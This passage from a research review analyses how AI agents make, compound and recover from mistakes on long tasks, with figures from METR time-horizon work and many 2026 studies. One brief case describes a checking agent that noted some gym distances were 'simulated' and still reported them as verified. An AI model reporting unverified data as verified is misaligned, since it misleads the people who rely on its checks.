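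The type of task mattered more than its length. Scores, which gave partial credit, fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. An early trial suggests that this is because agents need fewer steps for document work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. If each step the agent takes carries a risk of failure, a document task that takes a person an hour carries far less risk than a software task that takes a person just as long.

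The study and Hamilton's reanalysis therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Both compare success on tasks of different lengths, and neither compares early steps with late ones in the same run.

### Where the time horizons stand now

The tasks behind all these curves are now too short to test agents well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those were more often guesses. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

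In November 2026 METR published results from an updated set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every 7 months in METR's original 2025 paper. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced nothing that METR's staff found useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

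The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

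Nobody knows whether κ would stay near 0.6 on week-long tasks. Hamilton's tasks took humans up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern. The curve might flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or get steeper.

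## How often a first mistake decides the run

METR's pass-or-fail data don't show when a run went wrong. Finding that out requires reading the run step by step, which Rahman and colleagues did for all 2,518 runs in their collection. The runs included 1,851 terminal tasks (which they call computer use), 565 repairs to software repositories, and 102 bioinformatics analyses. Most came from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the best current models may recover from mistakes more often.

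The two people who marked the first mistakes agreed fairly well on whether a run contained one (Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and on which step it was (0.73). For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked labels from existing datasets that marked every step as correct or wrong.

### Mistakes and outcomes

In 804 runs the agent solved the task with no flagged mistake, and in 343 it solved the task despite one. In 783 runs it made a mistake and failed. In the remaining 588 it failed although no step met the definition of a mistake.

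Agents therefore solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. Runs without a flagged mistake succeeded only 58% of the time, so the 30.5% rate alone exaggerates how decisive first mistakes are. The gap between the two rates differs greatly from one kind of task to another. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's counts and rounded percentages.

| Kind of task | Runs | With a flagged mistake | Solved after a mistake | Solved without one |
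|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 565 | 259 | 72% | 76% |
| Computer use | 1,851 | 829 | 19% | 51% |
| Science | 102 | 38 | 5% | 78% |
| All | 2,518 | 1,126 | 30.5% | 58% |

In software engineering, runs with a flagged mistake succeeded almost as often as runs without one, but in computer use they succeeded less than half as often. The science figure is based on about two successes in 38 runs. The mistakes may account for only part of these gaps, because hard tasks make both mistakes and unrelated failures more likely.

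Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback agents get. A software agent can run the project's tests, which usually show whether an edit worked. Terminal tasks often provide no such check. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. For example, an agent can undo a bad edit to a source file more easily than it can restore an overwritten database.

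The 588 failures without a flagged mistake are 43% of all failures. The paper describes them as building up gradually over several weak decisions, but the labels show only that no single step met the definition of a mistake. An agent that never learnt a fact it needed would also be in this group, because the definition doesn't count choices that were reasonable on the evidence. So would an agent whose mistake the annotators missed. By these labels, a decisive first mistake explains at most 57% of the failures in this collection.

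### Noticing a mistake

The researchers had AI models read the reasoning that followed each first mistake and judge whether the agent ever acknowledged it. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never did. When agents did acknowledge the mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught it unprompted in about one run in seven.

The paper's own figures give little support to its argument that agents can't recover because they can't see their errors. Software agents missed 76% of their first mistakes and still solved most of the tasks. Within each kind of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by no more than two percentage points. Agents may mostly notice the mistakes that cause the most trouble, which would hide some benefit of noticing. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because the samples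 are smaller.

They also describe a "failure signature", in which the agent never notices the mistake, carries on and fails to recover. All three happened in 13.7% of runs with a first mistake, compared with about 19% if the three were unrelated. The rate is lower largely because the software agents, which noticed their mistakes least often, recovered most often.

The paper also reports that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct, with no sign of trouble at the end. Roughly half of these endings follow from the definition, because a failed run with no flagged mistake must end on a correct step. The label also covers only the step itself, so a run can end on a correct step and still be an obvious failure, as when an agent sensibly stops after running out of ideas.

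### What counts as a mistake

Taken literally, the definition of a mistake makes recovery impossible, since a step that leads away from *any* path to a solution leaves no path to recover by. The annotators can't have applied it that strictly, or they would have found no successful runs with mistakes. But the researchers later gave AI judges instructions with a similar slant, telling them to look for a step that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. Anyone who applies that test will tend to overlook mistakes that an agent quickly repaired, so the measured recovery rate will be low.

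*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition, counting any problematic step as an error. It studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that supplied Rahman's terminal tasks. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, while only 23% of the solved terminal runs in Rahman's collection contained a flagged mistake. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition, because the seven models in the Zhao study include all five that produced Rahman's terminal runs.

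The teams also differ on whether every failed run can be traced to a single mistake. Zhao and colleagues assigned a "decisive error" to each of their 1,184 failures, working backwards from the outcome. Rahman and colleagues found no first mistake in 43% of failed terminal runs. An annotator who has to name a decisive error in every failure will always name one, so the Zhao study can't show how often a single step decides the outcome.

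The recovery rates are still fairly close. In the Zhao data, about 1,620 runs contained an error and 27% of them succeeded, compared with 19% for Rahman's terminal runs. Under the looser definition, the successful runs include many repaired errors, but every failed run also counts as containing an error.

### Do wrong steps cluster?

In Rahman's collection, steps labeled wrong cluster strongly. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The researchers base their view that errors compound mainly on these figures.

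A simple model shows what such clustering would do to a run. Suppose each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before it. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and *b* the chance after a wrong one. Over many steps, the share of wrong steps settles at the value *w* for which

*w* = *a*(1 − *w*) + *bw*, so *w* = *a*/(1 + *a* − *b*).

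For software engineering, the model therefore predicts that 4.8% of steps (0.030/0.626) are wrong, which is close to the actual 4.3%.

The software runs averaged 28 steps. If a run starts at the average error rate, its chance of containing no errors is 0.952 × 0.970<sup>27</sup>, or about 42%. If errors were just as common but independent of one another, the chance would be 0.952<sup>28</sup>, or about 25%. Either way, a run averages 1.3 wrong steps, but when errors cluster, fewer runs contain any, and those that do average 2.3 instead of 1.8.

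Clustering of errors helps the agent if the average error rate is fixed and any mistake is fatal, as in the earlier two-step example. If instead the 3.0% stays fixed and each mistake causes extra errors, a run is about as likely to have no errors as it would be without compounding, but a run that does have errors has more of them.

In this model, streaks of wrong steps are short. They last 1/(1 − *b*) steps on average, which is 1.7 in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Most first mistakes are not followed by an unbroken series of errors. But a run can stay off course while its steps look fine, because an agent can do competent work based on a false assumption.

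The model underestimates the share of clean runs. It predicts that 42% of software runs should contain no errors, but 54% did. For computer use, where runs average 33 steps, it predicts 16%, but the actual share was 55%. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, because short runs are more often clean, but not all of it. Under the model, even a terminal run of 24 steps, about the median length, would be clean only 25% of the time. Something beyond the previous step therefore affects whether a whole run goes well or badly.

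Differences in task difficulty could explain why wrong steps tend to follow other wrong steps. Suppose that in 10% of runs the task is too hard for the agent and it gets 43% of steps wrong, while in the other 90% it gets 0.5% wrong, and that no step affects any other. Across all these runs, a wrong step would follow a correct one 3.0% of the time and a wrong one 39% of the time. These are almost exactly the published figures for software engineering, even though no mistake in this example causes another. This mixture would leave 78% of 28-step runs without a mistake and the two-state model would leave 42%, compared with an actual figure of 54%. A combination of the two would fit that figure, though hindsight in the labelling could also have increased the number of runs recorded as having no mistakes.

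Rahman and colleagues found further evidence of compounding when they asked an AI model to classify each mistake as fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. This fits a pattern in which an agent adopts a bad plan and then issues commands that fail because of it. But a judge model that reads the whole run can easily mistake unrelated errors for consequences of earlier ones, and two judge models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were consequences (a kappa of 0.64).

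### Clustering within a run

Comparing steps within the same run removes differences between tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee defined a task's "canonical path" as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the model being studied. A call to any other tool counts as off the path.

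In the pooled data, after a call on the path, the next call was off it 9% of the time. After an off-path call, the next was also off the path 51% of the time in successful runs and 59% in failed ones. But some runs are off the path throughout, perhaps because the agent has found another way to do the task. When Lee adjusted for each run's tendency to leave the path, an off-path call raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points, so around half of the raw difference came from differences between runs. The remaining effect is still large, and this kind of adjustment tends to understate such effects when runs are short.

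But an off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that looks something up with an unusual tool may need to call that tool several times in a row, and those calls would count as clustering even if the lookup worked. Lee's result makes it more plausible that a run's recent past affects its next step, but it doesn't show how often one mistake causes another.

### Early turning points

Several studies trace failure to an error near the start of the run. In half of the failed runs in the Zhao study, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

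In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it searched for the repository and tried to change into its directory. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong place, and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the agent was not in a repository. Zhao and colleagues judged the run unrecoverable from step 6, by which they mean only that the agent never recovered. In principle, an agent that understood the message at step 23 could have moved the files.

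Wang and colleagues at Villanova, whose reading of the Alex Turner log appears above, found that failures began even earlier. They examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The median run was 18% complete when the fault that led to the failure occurred. A further 67% of the run typically passed before the failure showed.

In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the agents' error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, an agent responsible for checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

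The sample contains only failures, so these figures can't show how often an early error leads to failure, or how often agents ignore contrary evidence. The sample excludes any run in which a team noticed the evidence, corrected its error and succeeded.

The annotator was also an AI model, Claude, instructed to look for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. The paper doesn't measure agreement between Claude and human annotators given the same instructions. Most of the runs already had a human label for the decisive step, but Claude ignored these labels. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, this was usually because the team's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind a later step.

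Failed runs also tend to continue long after they go wrong, which makes their mistakes look early as a fraction of the run. The Alex Turner run ended with 81 turns of waiting. If the agent had given up after one, the rename would have happened at the same step but much later as a fraction of the run. Zhao and colleagues found that only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after they became unrecoverable.

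First mistakes do not come early in every kind of work. In TRAVERSE, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues built from their labelled runs, the median first mistake in flawed terminal runs came at about step 7, and the median run lasted 24 steps. In flawed software engineering runs, it came at about step 14 of 23.

### Gradual drift

Lee reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. The Toolathlon data include 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, so neither task difficulty nor the model's general ability can explain the different outcomes. If an early mistake decides the outcome, the successful and failed runs should differ early on.

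Lee measured how closely each run kept to the canonical path by dividing the number of tools the run shared with the path by the number of tools in either. Over whole runs, successful attempts scored 0.060 higher than failed attempts by the same model at the same task. But the gap was close to zero a tenth of the way through, and at the halfway point it was 0.012 and not statistically significant. It became clear only in the last part of the run. Runs that left the path earlier also did not fail more often. Lee concludes that failure comes from gradual drift.

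This is a better comparison than a study of failures alone can offer, but the measure misses many important mistakes because it records only which tools an agent used, not what the agent did with them. The message to Mike Chen in the Alex Turner run would have counted as on the path, since messaging a colleague was the right tool to use. A false assumption about a file or a date would also go unrecorded until it led the agent to choose a different tool.

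Lee's main example looks like a single wrong turn. The task was to create a milestone on a software project, and one run finished it in six steps. A failed run by the same model made the same first five choices, used a different tool at the sixth step, and then made 32 more off-path calls without writing the required file. The wrong turn came about a sixth of the way through the failed run. The example is extreme, with a gap more than ten times the average, so it doesn't refute the general result. But it shows that an average of many runs can look like gradual drift even if some runs went wrong suddenly.

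*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar lack of early warning with a different method. It tests programs that try to predict failure during a run, and scores each one by the chance that it gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

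A predictor based only on how often a task's other runs failed scored 0.945 across 80,036 software runs. That rate was useless for comparing runs by the same model on the same task, and predictors that used the run itself did little better at first. They scored 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. In a second collection of 67,074 runs, the score stayed at about 0.5 through turn twenty.

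These results are another reason not to pool easy and hard tasks. They also partly support Lee, since a decisive early mistake should make a run's outcome more predictable.

A predictor can use an early mistake to forecast failure only if it can recognise the mistake. The predictors in the Esfandyaridoulabi study relied on features such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, most of which would not register a failed command that prints nothing. Even capable models struggle to recognise mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. The strongest judges that Rahman and colleagues tested could read the whole run, but found the exact first mistake in less than a third of flawed software and terminal runs.

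An early mistake that stays hidden for ten steps would therefore produce much the same data as no early mistake. To find out when the mistakes happen, researchers would need human labels for each step of both successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. None of these studies has reported that comparison.

### Which mistakes matter

The timing of a mistake may matter less than whether it changes anything outside the agent. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated actions that alter the environment, such as changing a booking, from actions that don't, such as looking one up. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, each additional deviation in an environment-changing action reduced the odds of success by up to 92% for the airline and up to 96% for the shop. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect.

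Cutting the odds of success by 92% lowers the probability of success by less than 92%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 92% leaves 0.32 to 1, which is a success rate of about 24%. That is still a severe loss from one action, but 92% is the largest effect among the models tested.

Part of the result comes from how τ-bench scores runs. It mainly compares the final database with the correct one, so a wrong change to the database is almost the same thing as a failure. A misread booking doesn't affect the score unless the agent acts on it. The finding doesn't show that false beliefs are harmless, because they may cause the wrong changes.

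The researchers also tested a safeguard, and the results are more persuasive than the correlation. The safeguard made the agent check and reconsider before each action that would change the environment, and it removed stale material from the context. A Qwen3 model's success rate rose by 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on software repair, relative to its baseline. Because the safeguard combines several changes, the gains can't be credited to the checks alone, but they do suggest that agents could have avoided some of these failures with a little more care before acting.

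### Making the task longer

Adding work to a task should reveal whether mistakes accumulate. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a test called HORIZON for this purpose. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They then collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

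Success stayed level or fell gradually as the first subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases. This doesn't fit *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, in which each added subtask lowers success by fewer percentage points than the one before. The pattern implies a hazard that rises with length, whereas Hamilton found the opposite in METR's data.

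The rise could come from early mistakes that do damage later, from a context that grows too long, or from added subtasks that are harder than the original ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues used an AI judge to look for causes, and found that planning errors and forgotten instructions were prominent among the failures. But an agent can forget an instruction because it read it long ago, without having made any earlier mistake. The judge's labels agreed closely with one person's on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84), but a label for the type of failure doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without its first mistake.

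## Whether one mistake causes the next

Wrong steps also cluster when a task is hard, so researchers can't tell from finished runs whether one mistake causes the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this requires an experiment. A researcher stops a run partway, saves its exact state, and has copies of the agent continue from there, some with the original history and some with an altered one. If nothing else differs and one group does better over many attempts, the altered history caused the difference.

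The two researchers list four ways to alter what the agent reads about its past. An experimenter can correct the errors in it, plant an error that never happened, attribute the same words to a different source, or replace it with harmless text of the same length. The harmless text is a control, because long contexts can cause errors by themselves.

An early mistake can affect later steps through this history or through the changes it made to the world. In the Alex Turner run, deleting the false claim from the history would test the first effect, and restoring the account's name would test the second. An experiment that edits only the history doesn't measure damage from changes to the world, so a small effect doesn't mean the mistake was harmless.

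### Wrong answers in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task with no environment that a mistake could damage. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first word is worth 12 and the second −30, the correct answers are 12 and −18. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

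The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not lower every later score. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context made the task harder, or the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length, the team replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy.

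Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history contained no errors, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers, which is self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in their context. A history full of wrong sums would serve as examples of getting sums wrong, and the model would continue the pattern.

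Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Greater size therefore largely prevented accuracy from falling over long runs, but it did not prevent self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when the history contains earlier ones.

Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. But this task suits the remedy unusually well, since the model needs only its last total and the new word. An agent that can no longer see its early steps may also lose its instructions. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking used up their context and they collapsed sooner.

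This is the clearest evidence that errors in a model's history cause further errors. But the experiment varied the share of wrong answers across a whole history rather than testing one early mistake. A single wrong total among 98 correct ones might have little effect.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based game). These estimates are much weaker evidence because they again rely on explaining failures after the fact.

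### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out private reasoning before each answer, and their developers train them to do this by rewarding correct results. When Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with this reasoning turned on, accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. Merely prompting other models to work step by step did not have this effect.

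The team gives two possible reasons. Training on results may weaken a model's tendency to continue the text in front of it. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning protects a model less when the wrong material is about the problem it is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table averages the published scores over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

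| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

Qwen3 belongs to the family that seemed immune in the running-total task. The tasks probably differ because a model can ignore an old total and redo the addition, while a wrong draft contains a complete argument about the problem the model is trying to solve. When models saw a wrong draft for a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, their new answers were closer in structure to the draft than the answers they gave without seeing it. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

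The damage can also build up. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it repeatedly revised its own previous answer, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

Cheng and colleagues chose problems that models solve only some of the time, so the losses would be smaller on easier problems. Even on these, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points. Self-conditioning in text alone therefore looks serious for small and older models but minor for the strongest ones tested, although neither study included this year's best models.

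### One wrong number carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the effect of a single early mistake, but only in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The model processed a ledger of up to 400 records. For each record, it had to copy a code, add two numbers, flag any code it had seen before, and write a running count of the records. Without an inserted mistake, it never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps.

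Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and was still off by exactly 10 about 20 steps later. When a message before each record stated the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

Every count after the change was wrong, but the model was still adding 1 correctly each time. It would have made no further mistakes under the running-total task's scoring rule, but an annotator who compared each line with the truth would mark every later count wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, and studies of cascades can disagree simply because they count errors differently. A single carried error also needs a different remedy from a series of new errors, since one lasting correction would fix it.

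The model could go wrong without an earlier mistake. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter version of the test, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone and in none when an accurate reminder of the count followed it each time. When filler of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 runs failed.

A single reminder, given just after the first wrong count, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received it, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. Accurate reminders at every step are easy to supply in an experiment but may be hard to supply in real use, because they require access to the true state.

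The ledger also shows that an error rate can rise without errors compounding. In runs with no mistakes of any kind so far, the model misjudged whether it had seen a code about once in 1,000 steps before step 200 and about once in 80 steps after it. None of these errors can have resulted from an earlier one. The rate rose partly because late records required the model to remember codes from much further back. The estimate is based on only 15 errors.

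### Whose mistake it appears to be

A model may also treat a wrong claim differently depending on who seems to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and told it to check its work. In the other versions, the same claim appeared again word for word as a user message, a tool output, or a note in the system's memory.

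Models pointed out the error far more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these changes significantly raised the rate, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never identified errors in its own reasoning but caught 87% of them in a memory note. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 7 points, so seeing the claim twice was not the main reason for the increase.

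This may be part of why the agents in Rahman's collection so rarely noticed their first mistakes without an error message. But the score counts only explicit corrections, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Changing the source of the error made little difference to their final answers. In a separate test, though, on problems it normally solved, Qwen2.5-72B carried a planted error into its final answer 83% of the time when the error was in its own reasoning and at most 3% of the time when it came from outside. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the effect of the source on what agents do is less certain than its effect on which errors they point out.

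The reasoning models had much less room to improve. GPT-OSS-20B already identified 77% of the errors in its own reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 identified all of them in a small check. The researchers tested each of the 12 combinations on only 30 problems, chosen because the model had missed the error when it wasn't asked to look for one.

### Mistakes left in the world

Programming agents build on files they have already changed, so their mistakes can do harm without appearing in the history. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 sequences of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Most sequences contain three bugs, and the fixes affect overlapping code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every sequence under three conditions.

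In the first condition, the researchers reset the project before each bug and applied the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In the second, the agent kept its earlier edits but started each bug with an empty context. In the third, it also kept the transcript of its earlier work. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition, 36.5% in the second and 36.9% in the third.

| What the agent starts from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
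|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fixes | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Its own edits | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Its own edits and transcript | 55% | 35% | 23% |

When the project had been properly repaired, agents did slightly better on the later bugs than on the earlier ones, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. Inheriting code that had not been properly repaired made the same model do much worse on the same bug.

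Agents fixed all the bugs in 20% of sequences when they continued from the developers' fixes and in 17% when they continued from their own edits. These totals imply that, after failing one of the first two bugs, agents solved the third in at least 56% of sequences with the developers' fixes, but in less than about 10% with their own edits. An early failure therefore made a later success very unlikely unless someone else repaired the code, in which case it did little harm.

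Keeping the transcript made almost no difference on average, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42% to 47%. If self-conditioning were strong in these agents, rereading old mistakes should have hurt them, but useful information in the transcript may have offset the harm. In this kind of work, mistakes seem to do most of their damage through the files.

It is less clear that the inherited problems were mistakes. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one case, the bug report named two files and the agent changed those two. The developers' fix covered five, and the tests for a later bug depended on the changes the agent hadn't made. By Rahman's definition, an agent that follows the bug report has made no mistake, because it had no evidence that more was necessary. Jin and colleagues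 accept that some of the later requirements were impossible to guess.

ChainSWE shows, with fairly recent models and real code, that unfinished or faulty work causes later failures. Such work does this mainly by making the next task harder, which is a different process from self-conditioning.

### When the history and the world disagree

Software that summarises or repairs an agent's record can easily clean up errors in it, which might help if errors in the history cause more errors. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of cleaning with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

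The first task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent had already entered a wrong choice, then had each model continue under four versions of the record. With the record unaltered, the models correctly filled 50% of the next few slots that still needed work. With an added user note that contained no useful information, the figure was 51%. A note that identified the mistake and supplied the right choice raised it to 66%. In the fourth version, the record falsely showed that the agent had entered the right choice, while the grid still held the wrong one. Hiding the mistake in this way lowered the figure from 50% to 44%.

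Models treating the slot as finished and never returning to it can't fully explain the loss, because nearly two-thirds of it came from other slots. The researchers have no explanation for that part. It is less surprising that the honest note helped, since it gave away an answer, and about three-quarters of its benefit was at the slot it named.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and also varied the state of the apps. It stopped each run just after the agent made a change to some data, for example by sending an email. The researchers then chose independently whether the change took effect and whether the app's reply reported success or failure. The table shows how often the models went on to complete the whole task.

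| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change did not happen | 28% | 45% |
| The change happened | 49% | 38% |

The same success message lowered performance by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and six of the eight models clearly showed the pattern. A false failure message could also lead a model to repeat a step that had already worked. In tasks where the step added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of cases after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. Agents restored from an earlier save repeat payments for much the same reason.

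The messages differed not only in whether they were true, but also in that only the failure message stated that no data had changed. Most of the models were also continuing a run that another model had started. Still, the results explain why a clean history hurt here, where the agent needed to know that its database was broken, but helped in the running-total task, where there was nothing outside the text to repair.

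### Going back or moving on

Someone who spots a mistake in a run can return the agent to the moment before the mistake or help it continue from where it is. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared these two remedies in *AndroidFlux* for agents that operate phones. They took 312 recorded runs in which an AI reviewer had located the first recoverable mistake, and had 18 models take over at different points.

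The gain from going back is the success rate when starting just before the mistake minus the success rate when starting just after it. To measure the gain from a good next action, the researchers left the mistake in place and supplied one more action, taken either from an attempt that later succeeded or from one that later failed. The table gives both gains in percentage points.

| Steps before the mistake | Runs | Gain from going back | Gain from a good next action |
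|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 or more | 96 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

Going back helped most with early mistakes. Supplying a good next action didn't help with the earliest mistakes and worked better than going back only for the latest, although it helped most in the middle group. The shift in favour of the supplied action was 12 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21) and appeared in 17 of the 18 models. Lim and colleagues suggest that a fresh attempt takes little effort early on, while an agent with a long history mostly needs the one action that gets it back on track. However, the second column compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show what an agent gains from advice compared with none.

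Going back to just before the mistake helps only a little, even though every run contained one. Among the stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62% of the time when starting just before the mistake and 58% when starting just after it. Gemini Flash 3.8 did slightly better when starting just after it. One reason may be that a model sent back to a difficult step can get it wrong again.

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the first mistake causes the failure by replacing it with the right action. It used 72 failed runs by Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a game where a program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any state. In each run, at least one action had made the remaining route longer or impossible. When the runs were replayed with the first such action unchanged, 8% succeeded. Replacing that action with the right one raised this to 59%, and correcting a later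 action instead helped far less. So in most of these runs the first wrong action caused the failure, at least for a small model in a simple game.

He and colleagues also left the mistake in place and supplied the right action on each of the next two turns. Success rose to 58%, almost as high as without the mistake. The model was usually still in a position to recover after its mistake, but it almost never did so without help.

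## Recovery and how it is trained

Several teams have tried to train models to recover without the kind of help that the model in He et al. needed. The skills the training needs to teach depend on which part of recovery fails.

Suppose an agent sends a customer an invoice and the request times out. The agent has to notice the problem and diagnose whether the invoice was lost or only the confirmation. It then has to undo the damage or work around it, and check the result. If it tries again without the diagnosis, the customer may get two invoices.

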